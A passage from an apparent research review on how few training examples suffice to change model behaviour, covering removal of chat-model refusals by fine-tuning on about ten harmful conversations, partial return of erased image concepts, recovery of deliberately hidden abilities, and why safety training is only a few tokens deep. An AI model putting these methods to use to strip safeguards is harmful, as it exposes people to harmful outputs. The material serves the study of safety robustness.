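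The training method clearly mattered, because an older form of reinforcement learning applied to the same ten prompts raised the rate of harmful output only modestly. The newer method hardly changed the quality of ordinary pictures, so it had not simply broken the model.

Unlike in the chat models, the effect spread only weakly to other categories. Violent and disturbing pictures increased less, and less consistently. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that removing refusals from a chat model works like a switch that exposes abilities it already has. An image model may never have learned to make some kinds of harmful picture well, and its safety training may have partly suppressed particular concepts. In that case, examples from one category can't supply what is missing in another. Russinovich and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits with how erasure removes one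 concept at a time.

### Abilities that prompts cannot reach

An image model can fail to draw something even when it has the ability. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, using very small diffusion models whose training they fully controlled. They trained the models on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each kind. Then they asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To succeed, a model had to learn size and colour as separate properties and combine them in a new way.

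The models learned the more conspicuous property first. Increasing the contrast between red and blue reduced the number of training steps they needed to learn colour, and increasing the difference in size did the same for size. When size was much more conspicuous than colour, a model asked for a small blue circle tended to draw a small red one early in training, then shifted quite suddenly towards drawing a blue one.

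The team described this turn with a simple formula for the result the model is heading towards at time t:

d(t) = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^−(t − s))

Here a is the early, mistaken target, b is the correct one, and s is the time of the switch. Long before s, the fraction is close to zero and the target is a small red circle. At s, the target is halfway between a and b. Long after s, it is a small blue circle.

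Around the turn, changing the model's internal activity could already produce the correct picture, although an ordinary prompt still failed. The model therefore gained the ability first and only later connected it to the prompt.

Park and colleagues suggest that larger generative models also have such hidden abilities, but experiments on coloured circles can't establish that. Still, the result is a reason to expect that a few examples could sometimes bring out a hidden ability in an image model, because training would only have to connect the prompt to something the model can already do.

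### Speech, video, robots and biology

Speech models can imitate a new voice from a few seconds of audio, usually without any training on that voice. VALL-E, which Microsoft announced in January 2023, was trained on about 60,000 hours of English speech. Given a three-second recording and some text, it reads the text in a similar voice. The recording works like examples in a chat model's prompt, conditioning the output without changing any weights. VALL-E 2, from 2024, works in the same general way. AdaSpeech, a Microsoft system from 2021, instead fine-tuned a speech model for each new voice on about 20 sentences, or one minute of speech. Those 20 sentences are comparable to the photographs used to fine-tune an image model with DreamBooth.

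A video model can learn a movement from a single clip. Tune-A-Video, from late 2022, started with an image model, added components that link one frame to the next, and fine-tuned it on one captioned clip. A user could then keep the movement and change the subject, for instance by replacing a skiing man with a cartoon character. The image model could already generate the new subject, so the clip mainly had to supply the motion. Counting the clip as one example also understates the data, because it contains many frames.

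Robots have generally needed tens of demonstrations for each new task. A demonstration is usually a recording of the camera images and the robot's movements as a person guides it through the task. OpenVLA, an open robot model from 2024, trained on about 970,000 demonstrations, and its developers adapted it to new set-ups with 10 to 150 more. In June 2025, Google DeepMind said its Gemini Robotics On-Device model could be adapted to new tasks with 50 to 100 demonstrations. Robots have less room for error than image generators, whose users can make several pictures and keep the best.

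Biological sequence models learn from DNA or proteins much as language models learn from text. Some developers have left sequences from certain viruses out of the training data, as with the DNA model Evo 2 in 2025, to keep the models from becoming useful for dangerous work. This made the released model less capable, but later tests found that fine-tuning could restore part of the missing ability. Such fine-tuning is closer to teaching than to elicitation, because the new data had to supply the missing sequences.

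### Comparing the numbers

| Kind of model | Change in behaviour | Examples | Method | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo loses refusals | 10 conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | 88.8% of answers fully compliant |
| Image | New subject | 3–5 photographs | Textual Inversion | Likeness and match to the prompt |
| Image | New subject | 3–5 photographs, plus about 1,000 generated pictures | DreamBooth | Likeness, variety and match to the prompt |
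| Image | New kind of picture | 10 images | Adapting a GAN | Resemblance and variety |
| Image | Erased guns partly return | 4 photographs of a dog | DreamBooth after ESD erasure | Rate rises from 2% to 24% |
| Image | Safety training weakens | 10 prompts | Reinforcement learning | Effect similar to 200 prompts |
| Speech | New voice | About 20 sentences | Fine-tuning | Naturalness and similarity of the voice |
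| Speech | New voice | 3 seconds of audio | Conditioning, no training | Similarity of the voice |
| Video | New movement | 1 clip | Fine-tuning an extended image model | Smoothness and match to the prompt |
| Robot | New task | 50–100 demonstrations | Fine-tuning | Completion of the task |

The entries in the third column use units of different sizes. At one bit per token, a 200-token chat answer holds about 200 bits. VALL-E represents speech with 600 codes a second, each worth 10 bits, so a three-second recording holds 18,000 bits. A 100-kilobyte photograph holds 800,000 bits, so four of them contain about 1,600 times as much data as ten such chat answers.

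Most of the data in a photograph of a dog doesn't help a model learn about the dog, though. For example, the exact position of every blade of grass takes many bits to record. A ten-word refusal contains very little data, but nearly all of it may be relevant to the behaviour the trainer wants to change.

One example also provides more training for some models than for others. A diffusion model sees a photograph with new noise each time, so 1,000 repetitions give it 1,000 slightly different problems, whereas a chat model trained repeatedly on the same answer predicts the same tokens each time. A 30-second robot demonstration recorded at ten movements a second contains 300 movements to imitate, each with its own camera view.

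Excess description length would make a fairer comparison because it counts only the information that helps with new cases. It would be less exact for images than for text, because a language model's token probabilities give the number of bits directly, while the usual training loss of a diffusion model gives only an upper bound on the bits needed to encode a picture. The measures of success would still differ, and there is no natural way to compare a likeness of 0.85 with a compliance rate of 80%.

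## Does the number depend on which part of the model is trained?

The same examples can be enough with one method and too few with another. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, gave Gemma 2 models examples of 23 difficult reasoning tasks in three ways. They put the examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on them, or combined the two by fine-tuning on prompts that already contained other examples and keeping examples in the prompt afterwards. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the smallest and largest models:

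| Method | 2 billion parameters, 30 examples | 2 billion, about 150 examples | 27 billion, 30 examples | 27 billion, about 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 37.2 | 37.6 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 50.7 | 62.6 | 72.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 67.5 | 72.3 | 81.8 |

To score 50%, the smaller model needs at most 30 examples with the combined method and between 30 and 150 with fine-tuning. It never reaches 50% with prompting. Prompting was ahead of fine-tuning at 30 examples, but the other 120 examples barely improved its results. Bornschein and colleagues estimate that the combined method needs three to ten times fewer examples than the others for the same score. They gave the models no instructions, so the examples also had to convey the task. A sentence of explanation might have narrowed some of these gaps.

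Earlier comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning contradicted each other, and Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute this to unequal conditions. Some studies that favoured prompting had fine-tuned for only one to five passes over the data. Ghosh and colleagues gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 strings from an invented language. They tested whether each model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with one error, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the model families ranged from 0.59 (Llama 3) to 0.78 (Qwen). The best number of passes had a median of 7.5 for Llama 2 and 37 for Llama 3, so a study that fixed it at five would have underrated fine-tuning for both.

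Whether fine-tuning or prompting works better also depends on the task. Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025) tested the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 13 benchmarks in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*. On planning puzzles, fine-tuning did much better than putting examples in the prompt. On grammatical labelling, prompting did better with 64 examples, and the two methods were roughly level at 128. The task also mattered in *The Elicitation Game*, which studied deliberately hidden abilities. Prompting could bring out hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover the hidden coding ability of the circuit-broken models.

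### How many examples is a written prompt worth?

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the information in a prompt's wording. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, in two ways. The first added an untrained output layer, called a head, that learned to sort the model's internal activity into categories. The second put each item into a sentence with a blank, such as "Based on the previous passage, …?", and trained the model to fill the blank with a word like "yes" or "no". They trained both versions on the same examples, from ten to the full dataset, over 1,892 runs.

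This gave two dose-response curves per task. At each accuracy that both versions reached, Le Scao and Rush measured how many more examples the head needed, and then averaged over the range:

advantage = 1 / (a₂ − a₁) × ∫ [n_head(a) − n_prompt(a)] da, from a₁ to a₂

Here a is the accuracy, n(a) is the number of examples a version needs to reach it, and a₁ and a₂ are the lowest and highest accuracies the two curves share. If the head needs 300 examples to reach 70% and the prompt needs 100, the prompt's advantage at that accuracy is 200 examples.

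On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples. It was worth about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 90 on CB, a very small dataset. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt was worth about minus 420 examples, meaning the head needed fewer. Two other estimates, 288 and 384, had margins of error nearly as large as the estimates themselves.

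To separate the effect of the sentence format from that of the answer words, Le Scao and Rush ran a control experiment that replaced words like "yes" and "no" with random first names. The model then had to learn from the examples what each name meant. On MNLI the prompt was still worth about 3,400 examples, so nearly all its value lay in the sentence format. On CB its value dropped from 90 examples to 12, because there was too little data to learn what the names meant. These figures come from a small 2019 model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Even so, any report of examples-to-unlock clearly needs to include the wording around the examples.

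### Soft prompts need either data or a good start

Lester and colleagues showed that a soft prompt can match full fine-tuning on a large model, but they used the complete training sets of their benchmark and 30,000 steps per task. Under those conditions, larger models needed fewer trained vectors. Most smaller models needed about 20, while a model with 11 billion parameters gave strong results with one. At that size, starting from random vectors worked as well as starting from the vectors of real words.

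Neither comfort survives a shortage of data. Gu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *PPT*, repeated the experiment on an 11-billion-parameter model with 32 examples per task. In judging whether a film review was positive, the soft prompt scored 70.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points between runs, and full fine-tuning scored 91.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. On BoolQ, the scores were 61.0% and 80.8%. Starting from the vectors of real words lowered the film-review score to below 60%, close to guessing. Adding a short written phrase to the soft prompt raised it to 87.6%. (The team used another 32 examples to choose the training settings, so a strict count would be 64.)

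The soft prompt had about 410,000 trained numbers, more than enough for a choice between two answers, but good values for them were hard to find from 32 examples. Gu and colleagues therefore first trained the soft prompt on unlabelled text, with exercises such as choosing which of six sentences comes next. From that starting point, soft prompts matched or beat full fine-tuning on many tasks with 32 examples.

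*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) still lists unstable training and sensitivity to the starting point among prompt tuning's main problems. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) avoids a random start by converting the worked examples into the initial vectors, which it then trains. This beat ordinary soft prompts by a wide margin on every benchmark tested, and giving the ordinary prompts the same number of vectors did not reliably improve their results.

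### When does LoRA need more examples than full fine-tuning?

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learns as much from each example as full fine-tuning does, provided that it is applied to all the model's layers and has enough capacity to store the information in the data. The company cites earlier research in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. Rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, which would store about 6 million bits at that rate. If each token carries one bit, that is enough for 30,000 answers of 200 tokens each. Redirecting a model with ten or a thousand short examples would therefore use far less than the available capacity.

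LoRA does fall behind full fine-tuning on much larger datasets. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, LoRA at each rank matched the learning curve of full fine-tuning for a certain number of steps and then learned more slowly, with lower ranks slowing earlier. The runs showed no fixed floor. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proves that there must be a limit, because k trained numbers of b bits each can carry at most k × b bits. If examples in the prompt help the model by more than this limit allows, the adapter will never match them, however much data it is trained on.

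The limit also depends on the model's earlier training. Donoway and colleagues report that when a model was first trained on related tasks, the point at which adapters fall behind shifted by more than a factor of ten. An adapter may therefore be big enough to elicit an ability the model already has, but far too small to teach that ability to a model that lacks it. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that also uses excess description length, reports that such limits reliably predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

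Where LoRA is applied in the model matters even with little data. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately and hold most of the weights. Thinking Machines Lab used LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, training 250 million weights in the attention layers in one run and 240 million in the MLP layers in another. Training the MLP layers worked clearly better, and adding the attention layers brought no further gain. The paper that introduced LoRA had recommended using it on the attention layers alone. Many later studies did so, which may explain some reports that LoRA is inferior. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a more careful comparison, with 10 to 20 runs per condition, in which LoRA trailed by only 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000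 examples.

Some studies found that LoRA lagged full fine-tuning most when examples were fewest, although its limited capacity should matter most when there are many. In *QR-LoRA* (2025), full fine-tuning beat two versions of LoRA by about four points with 2,000 examples from MNLI, but the better version had caught up by 10,000. Bohnet and colleagues found that LoRA learned grammatical labelling poorly from 16 examples, while full fine-tuning learned it well from the same number.

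The learning rate is a likely reason LoRA appears to need more examples. One of LoRA's two matrices starts at zero, so changes to the other have almost no effect at first, and the adapter learns slowly. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under 100 steps, which include most runs with ten examples. Reusing the learning rate from full fine-tuning could easily make LoRA seem to need more examples. Bohnet and colleagues deliberately used common default settings without searching for the best ones, so we can't tell from their result whether LoRA itself or its settings made the difference. LoRA can work with ten examples, since that was enough to break down Llama-3.1-8B's refusals.

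### Learning rates and repeated passes with few examples

A high learning rate makes up for a lack of examples but damages the model's other abilities. When Bohnet and colleagues fully fine-tuned Gemma at their highest rate, it quickly learned to label words but lost the ability to answer general-knowledge questions. It also began labelling the words of other instructions instead of following them. At a tenth of that rate, the model avoided the worst of this damage but failed to learn the labelling. With LoRA, the model learned the skill from 64 examples and kept its general knowledge, though with 512 examples its score on the general-knowledge questions also fell below 20%. The number of examples needed for full fine-tuning can therefore look impressively low when nobody has checked what else the model lost.

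Repeated passes over the examples make it possible to train with a low learning rate. Le Scao and Rush did this because fine-tuning with a new head is otherwise erratic. They trained for at least 250 steps however few examples they had, which sometimes meant more than 100 passes. Ghosh and colleagues found that showing the same strings twice in a prompt made results worse, because the copies took up space that new strings could have used.

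Choosing the learning rate and the number of passes normally requires examples held back from training. Bornschein and colleagues avoided this by testing the model on each example just before training on it, then keeping the settings with the best running score. The sum of these losses is also the first term in excess description length, so one training run can supply both the score and that term.

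### How few trained numbers are enough?

Donoway and colleagues had already tested the lower limit in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They trained a few randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed:

recovery = (score − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score)

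Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap in score between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across several kinds of task and model, recovery followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of parameters grew. Choosing the parameters more carefully might reduce the number needed.

Morris and colleagues needed a different construction to reach 13 numbers, because even rank-1 LoRA trains millions. They break each weight matrix down into its main directions, generate a set of fixed random matrices that mix those directions, and train only the amount of each random matrix to add:

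W′ = W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original weights, and the matrices P are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v. Many layers can share the same v, so one number can alter the whole model, but only in a direction fixed in advance.

Besides school mathematics, the team trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on 8,523 harder problems and averaged their scores over six mathematics tests:

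| Model | Trained numbers | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | none | 32.7 | – |
| 3 billion parameters | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| 3 billion parameters | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| 3 billion parameters | all | 48.0 | 100% |
| 7 billion parameters | none | 40.3 | – |
| 7 billion parameters | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 7 billion parameters | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 7 billion parameters | all | 55.2 | 100% |

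(The scores for "none" and "all" come from another team's report, so small differences in testing may affect the last column.)

The larger model recovered more with fewer trained numbers, as with Lester and colleagues' soft prompts. Larger models can also need fewer examples. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 29 worked solutions from another model, DeepSeek R1, recovered substantial reasoning performance. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

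The model family matters too. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same score, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and that training a few numbers may be enough to make a model write longer solutions, which helps in mathematics. All their tests were mathematical, so training 13 numbers may help less in other subjects.

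### One prompt can yield thousands of attempts

Such tiny updates worked much better with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. On school mathematics, raising the number of trained parameters from 13 to 120 took Morris and colleagues' reinforcement-learning score from 91% to 95%, but their supervised score only from 83% to 84%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Their explanation is that a written solution mixes useful reasoning with incidental wording, and supervised training makes the model reproduce both. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, about enough for one 200-token answer. A reward contains much less information, but all of it concerns whether the answer was right.

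The information from one reinforcement-learning prompt depends on how many answers the model writes and how often it succeeds. With k answers, each marked right or wrong, one pass over the prompt supplies at most k × H(p) bits, where p is the chance of a right answer and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Grading 16 answers to a problem that the model solves half the time gives up to 16 bits of information. If the model solves the problem 90% of the time, the grades give about 7.5 bits, and if it always or never solves it, they give none. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million graded answers. Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "one example" in reinforcement learning unless they also know the number of graded answers.

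Supervised fine-tuning can also use a model's own attempts. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared this with reinforcement learning on a counting task, using LoRA on Qwen3-4B-Base with the same prompts and grader. Reinforcement learning scored 8.4 points higher on easy prompts and 9.2 points higher on prompts of mixed difficulty, even when both methods used the same number of attempts. Poor tuning of the supervised method probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chaudhry searched 27 combinations of settings for it and none for reinforcement learning. The difference may come from the wrong answers, which rejection sampling discards but reinforcement learning uses to make similar mistakes less likely.

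## Why can so few examples be enough?

Pretraining text includes code by careful and careless programmers, advice from patient experts, and the speech of characters who lie and threaten. A language model learns to continue all of it. A few examples may therefore be enough because they only have to make an existing behaviour more probable than the model's usual one, rather than build a new behaviour.

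### Choosing among behaviours the model already has

Imagine a chat model with two possible behaviours, a usual one and a rare one, and odds of a million to one against the rare one. Someone trains it on examples that are each about 7.4 times as probable under the rare behaviour as under the usual one. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so each example supplies 2 nats of evidence. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on evidence, every independent example multiplies the odds by 7.4:

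odds after n examples = (1 / 1,000,000) × e^(2n)

The odds become even when 2n equals the natural logarithm of a million, which is 13.8. That takes 6.9 examples, or seven in practice.

| Examples | Odds for the rare behaviour | Probability of the rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 7 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 8 | 8.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 485 | 99.8% |

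A researcher who tried only four and ten examples would see almost no effect and then an almost complete one.

The number of examples needed depends little on how rare the behaviour is. If the starting odds are a billion to one against, reaching even odds takes about 10.4 examples instead of 6.9. The strength of the evidence in each example matters far more. An example of insecure code might supply only 0.01 nats of evidence for malice, and reaching even odds would then take nearly 1,400 examples. These odds and strengths are invented, so the calculation can't predict a count for any real model, but it shows how the same process could need ten examples for one behaviour and thousands for another.

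Gradient training differs from Bayesian updating in several ways. A Bayesian learner would gain nothing from a second copy of an example, whereas gradient training changes the weights again on every pass. Donoway and colleagues point out that the learning rate can also affect how much information a training run extracts, even when the starting model and data are the same.

Gradient training also differs from Bayes' rule in that it gives the latest examples far more influence. Under Bayes' rule, evidence adds up to the same total in any order, so one safety example should hardly count against a thousand harmful ones. But in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one safety example, given last, was enough to restore refusals.

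Finally, Bayes' rule can only shift probability among behaviours that the learner's prior already includes, and favouring one leaves the others intact. Gradient training, however, can create a new behaviour, make the model memorise the examples or damage unrelated abilities. So even if a few examples are enough, the model may not have had the behaviour all along.

### Measuring what the model learns

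Excess description length (EDL), introduced earlier, measures the useful information that training moves into the model. Donoway and colleagues also write it as a sum over the examples:

EDL = Σ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

Here θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on example i, and ℓ is its loss, in bits, on the answer yᵢ to the prompt xᵢ. The finished model is θ*, and L_test is its average loss on new cases. Each term measures how much worse the model was at that point than the finished model is.

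The bits measure how long a message someone would need to reproduce the training. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same training program. Both have the prompts, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers. She can send him the answers, compressed using the model's own predictions, instead of billions of weights. An answer that the model gives a one-in-eight probability takes three bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical and later answers usually take fewer bits.

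The total that Alice sends is the sum of the first-encounter losses. EDL is that total minus what she would still have to send for the same number of new answers after training. It can be negative if training continues so long that the model gets worse at new cases. EDL is also noisy for small datasets, because its relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. That uncertainty is about ten times as large for ten examples as for a thousand.

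Donoway and colleagues work through simplified cases to show how EDL behaves. EDL should be zero when the labels are random. If each answer is a random choice among four labels, sending 100 answers takes 200 bits, and sending 100 new ones after training would take another 200, however well the model has memorised the first set. Random labels are therefore a useful control, because a clearly positive EDL means that the data contained something to learn.

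A model can learn a lot from one example when it only has to find out which rule applies. It could reasonably respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example shows which kind of response the trainer wants, and the model can then respond to every other sum in the same way. If m rules are equally likely and only one fits the example, the example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or 10 bits for 1,024 rules.

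The paper also argues that even a yes-or-no answer can supply many bits about the rule, but this is true only of surprising answers. On average, a yes-or-no answer can supply at most one bit. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, of which one predicts "yes" and the rest predict "no". A "yes" then supplies 10 bits, but its probability is only 1 in 1,024. A "no" eliminates a single rule, and the average over both answers is about 0.01 bits.

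Small training sets can still carry plenty of information because most training answers are much longer than one word, and because the trainer tends to choose a behaviour that the model would hardly ever produce, which makes the examples surprising. For example, compliance is very surprising from a model that almost always refuses.

A task that depends on many separate facts behaves differently. Suppose there are K facts, each example shows one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. The expected EDL after n examples is then approximately

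EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

The table works this out for 100 facts worth 10 bits each, and compares it with the choice among 1,024 rules, where the first example supplies 10 bits and later ones add nothing:

| Examples | Facts seen | Total EDL, facts | EDL per example, facts | EDL per example, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5 bits | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 264 bits | 2.6 | 0.1 |
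| 179 | 83% | 534 bits | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 99% | 960 bits | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1,000 bits | 1.0 | 0.01 |

The first ten examples add little because the model still lacks 90 of the facts. Those examples took about 95 bits to send, and ten new ones would still take 90 bits. Returns per example then rise until most of the facts have appeared, and fall as repeats become common. Seeing every fact takes 519 examples on average because the last few are slow to appear. With the choice among rules, returns per example fall from the start. Researchers can use this difference to tell teaching from elicitation without knowing in advance what the model can do.

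However, learning a format can be mistaken for elicitation. Many tasks require both an ability and a set way of presenting the answer, such as "The answer is X". The model usually learns the format within a few examples, and as it does, EDL per example can fall as it would in elicitation, even though the rest of the data teaches a new ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. The effect of format can be large, as the reinforcement-learning experiment with one mathematics problem showed.

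EDL is also an average over the test cases, which makes it a poor guide to rare ones. A rule that saves 5 bits per question on 1% of questions adds only 0.05 bits to the average. If an ability matters for only a few dangerous requests, training could unlock it completely while barely changing the EDL on a broad mix of questions.

### Elicitation takes far less information than teaching

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured EDL in real language models. It found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance. The tests covered several model families and included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning.

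This result would be circular if researchers used "elicitation" for any improvement that takes little data. Donoway and colleagues describe a controlled experiment that addresses this objection. They took a task that a model would normally have to learn from scratch and first trained the model on the underlying skill, such as multiplication in operator notation. The task stayed the same, but the amounts of information that mark the thresholds of learning fell by a factor of 10 to 100. EDL per token also fell as the dataset grew, whereas without the extra training it had risen at first. Only the model's earlier training had changed, so that training must have caused the difference. When the team shuffled the labels at random, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as it should.

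These measurements are the best evidence that few examples are enough because the model already has most of what it needs. But they don't explain some of the most striking counts, the results with a single mathematics problem or a single harmful prompt. Those results used reinforcement learning, while EDL covers supervised fine-tuning, and the team says that reinforcement learning needs further theory. EDL also measures only how much better the model predicts, so it doesn't show what changed inside the model.

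### The shortest program that does the job

EDL describes one training run, and a better run might have had a lower EDL. Task complexity covers every possible way of adapting the model. It is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model's weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use it to restate the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA*. In their version, many tasks of practical interest need only a short program with the model but would need a very long one without it. They don't set a cut-off for "short" because none seems more principled than another.

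In their experiments, a program is a Python script plus its prompt, training examples or adapter weights. Standard software libraries and the model's own weights don't count towards its length. The model compresses the text in the same way as Alice's messages, so examples to which it already assigns high probability take up little space.

Prompts mostly gave the best scores among the shortest programs. Fine-tuning on a subset of the data did best at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

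Much of the 4,358-bit program that took OLMo3-32B to 72% in school mathematics is overhead, since the script takes about 3,700 bits in programs that use a prompt. A prompt program of this length would have only about 650 bits left for examples, enough for about three 200-token answers at one bit per token. In translation, a similarly short program of 3,992 bits raised OLMo3-7B's English-to-French score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

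Higher scores require much longer programs. OLMo3-32B reached 78.4% in mathematics with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one ordinary photograph file. That program was some 275 times as long as the one that scored six points lower, and much larger programs improved little on it. This helps to settle the disagreement between *LIMA* and Raghavendra and colleagues, who objected that scores keep rising as examples are added. Both observations can be true of one model, because a few thousand bits can be enough for most of the performance while the last few points take many more.

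The team also compared models at different stages of training. With randomly set weights, OLMo3-7B never scored above 1.1% in mathematics, whatever the program. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. To reach its best score for following instructions, the pretrained model needed about 25 million bits, while the post-trained model needed fewer than 10,000. Post-training therefore greatly shortened the program needed to reach good performance that pretraining had already made possible. This matters for interpreting the smallest counts for refusals and mathematics, because most of them come from models that had already been post-trained.

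Part of that drop may simply be because the post-training data included training questions for both tests. The figures are also upper bounds, because no general method can find the shortest program. Such a method would have to check every shorter program, and some of those never finish running. The low figures are therefore more informative than the high ones, because five million bits for the pretrained model could mean either that it needs a lot of information or that nobody has yet found a shorter program. The team combined fine-tuning on a few examples with a few trained parameters, but this did not shorten its programs.

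Low task complexity doesn't always mean that few examples are enough. The length of an adapter program includes the finished weights but not the data used to train them, and the team trained its mathematics adapters on a collection of 395,000 examples. Only programs that contain their own examples give direct evidence of how many are needed, and even their length leaves out the work of finding a good set.

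### Refusals depend on the first few words

None of this explains why refusals are so much easier to remove than most other habits. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this is because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was after pretraining. Some of the team had worked on the 2023 study behind the ten-example figure.

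Refusals are very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To find out how much those words do by themselves, Qi and colleagues took pretrained models with no safety training, supplied the opening words of a refusal, and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to the same 330 requests as in the 2023 study:

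| Opening words | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Gemma-7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Models without any safety training looked almost as safe as chat models when their answers were made to begin with a five-word apology and refusal. They had already learned from pretraining that, in ordinary text, people who apologise and decline to do something rarely go on to do it. Safety training can therefore succeed by making a few opening words more probable. In a comparison of chat models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers, the probabilities differed mostly in the first few tokens.

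Fine-tuning can undo such a narrow change quickly. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens had the highest loss and produced the largest gradients, because the model gave a compliant opening a lower probability than the rest of the answer. Compliant answers to very different requests probably open in similar ways, in which case every example would push the same few probabilities in the same direction.

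Two further experiments test whether the opening words are the cause. In the first, the team fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same harmful examples but penalised changes to the first five tokens much more than changes to later ones. Llama then gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma did so 1.9% of the time, compared with 81.6%. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning does its damage mainly by changing the opening words.

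In the other experiment, the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer, which extended the effect of safety training to later tokens. The new model kept its refusals somewhat better when the team fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed them. If shallow safety training were the whole reason that a few examples are enough, this deeper training should have protected the model much better.

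Why does safety training stay so shallow? Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical answer for training that lowers the expected harm of a model's answers while keeping the model close to its pretrained version. Let hₜ be the harm to be expected from an answer once its first t tokens are known. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is

Σₜ E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))]

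The covariance at position t measures whether the choice of token yₜ affects the expected harm. If an answer has opened with a refusal and will be harmless whatever comes next, the choice has no effect and the covariance is zero. The same is true if the answer is already certain to be harmful. Once the outcome is settled, training gets no signal from later tokens, so more data or longer training of the same kind wouldn't extend the safety training further into the answer.

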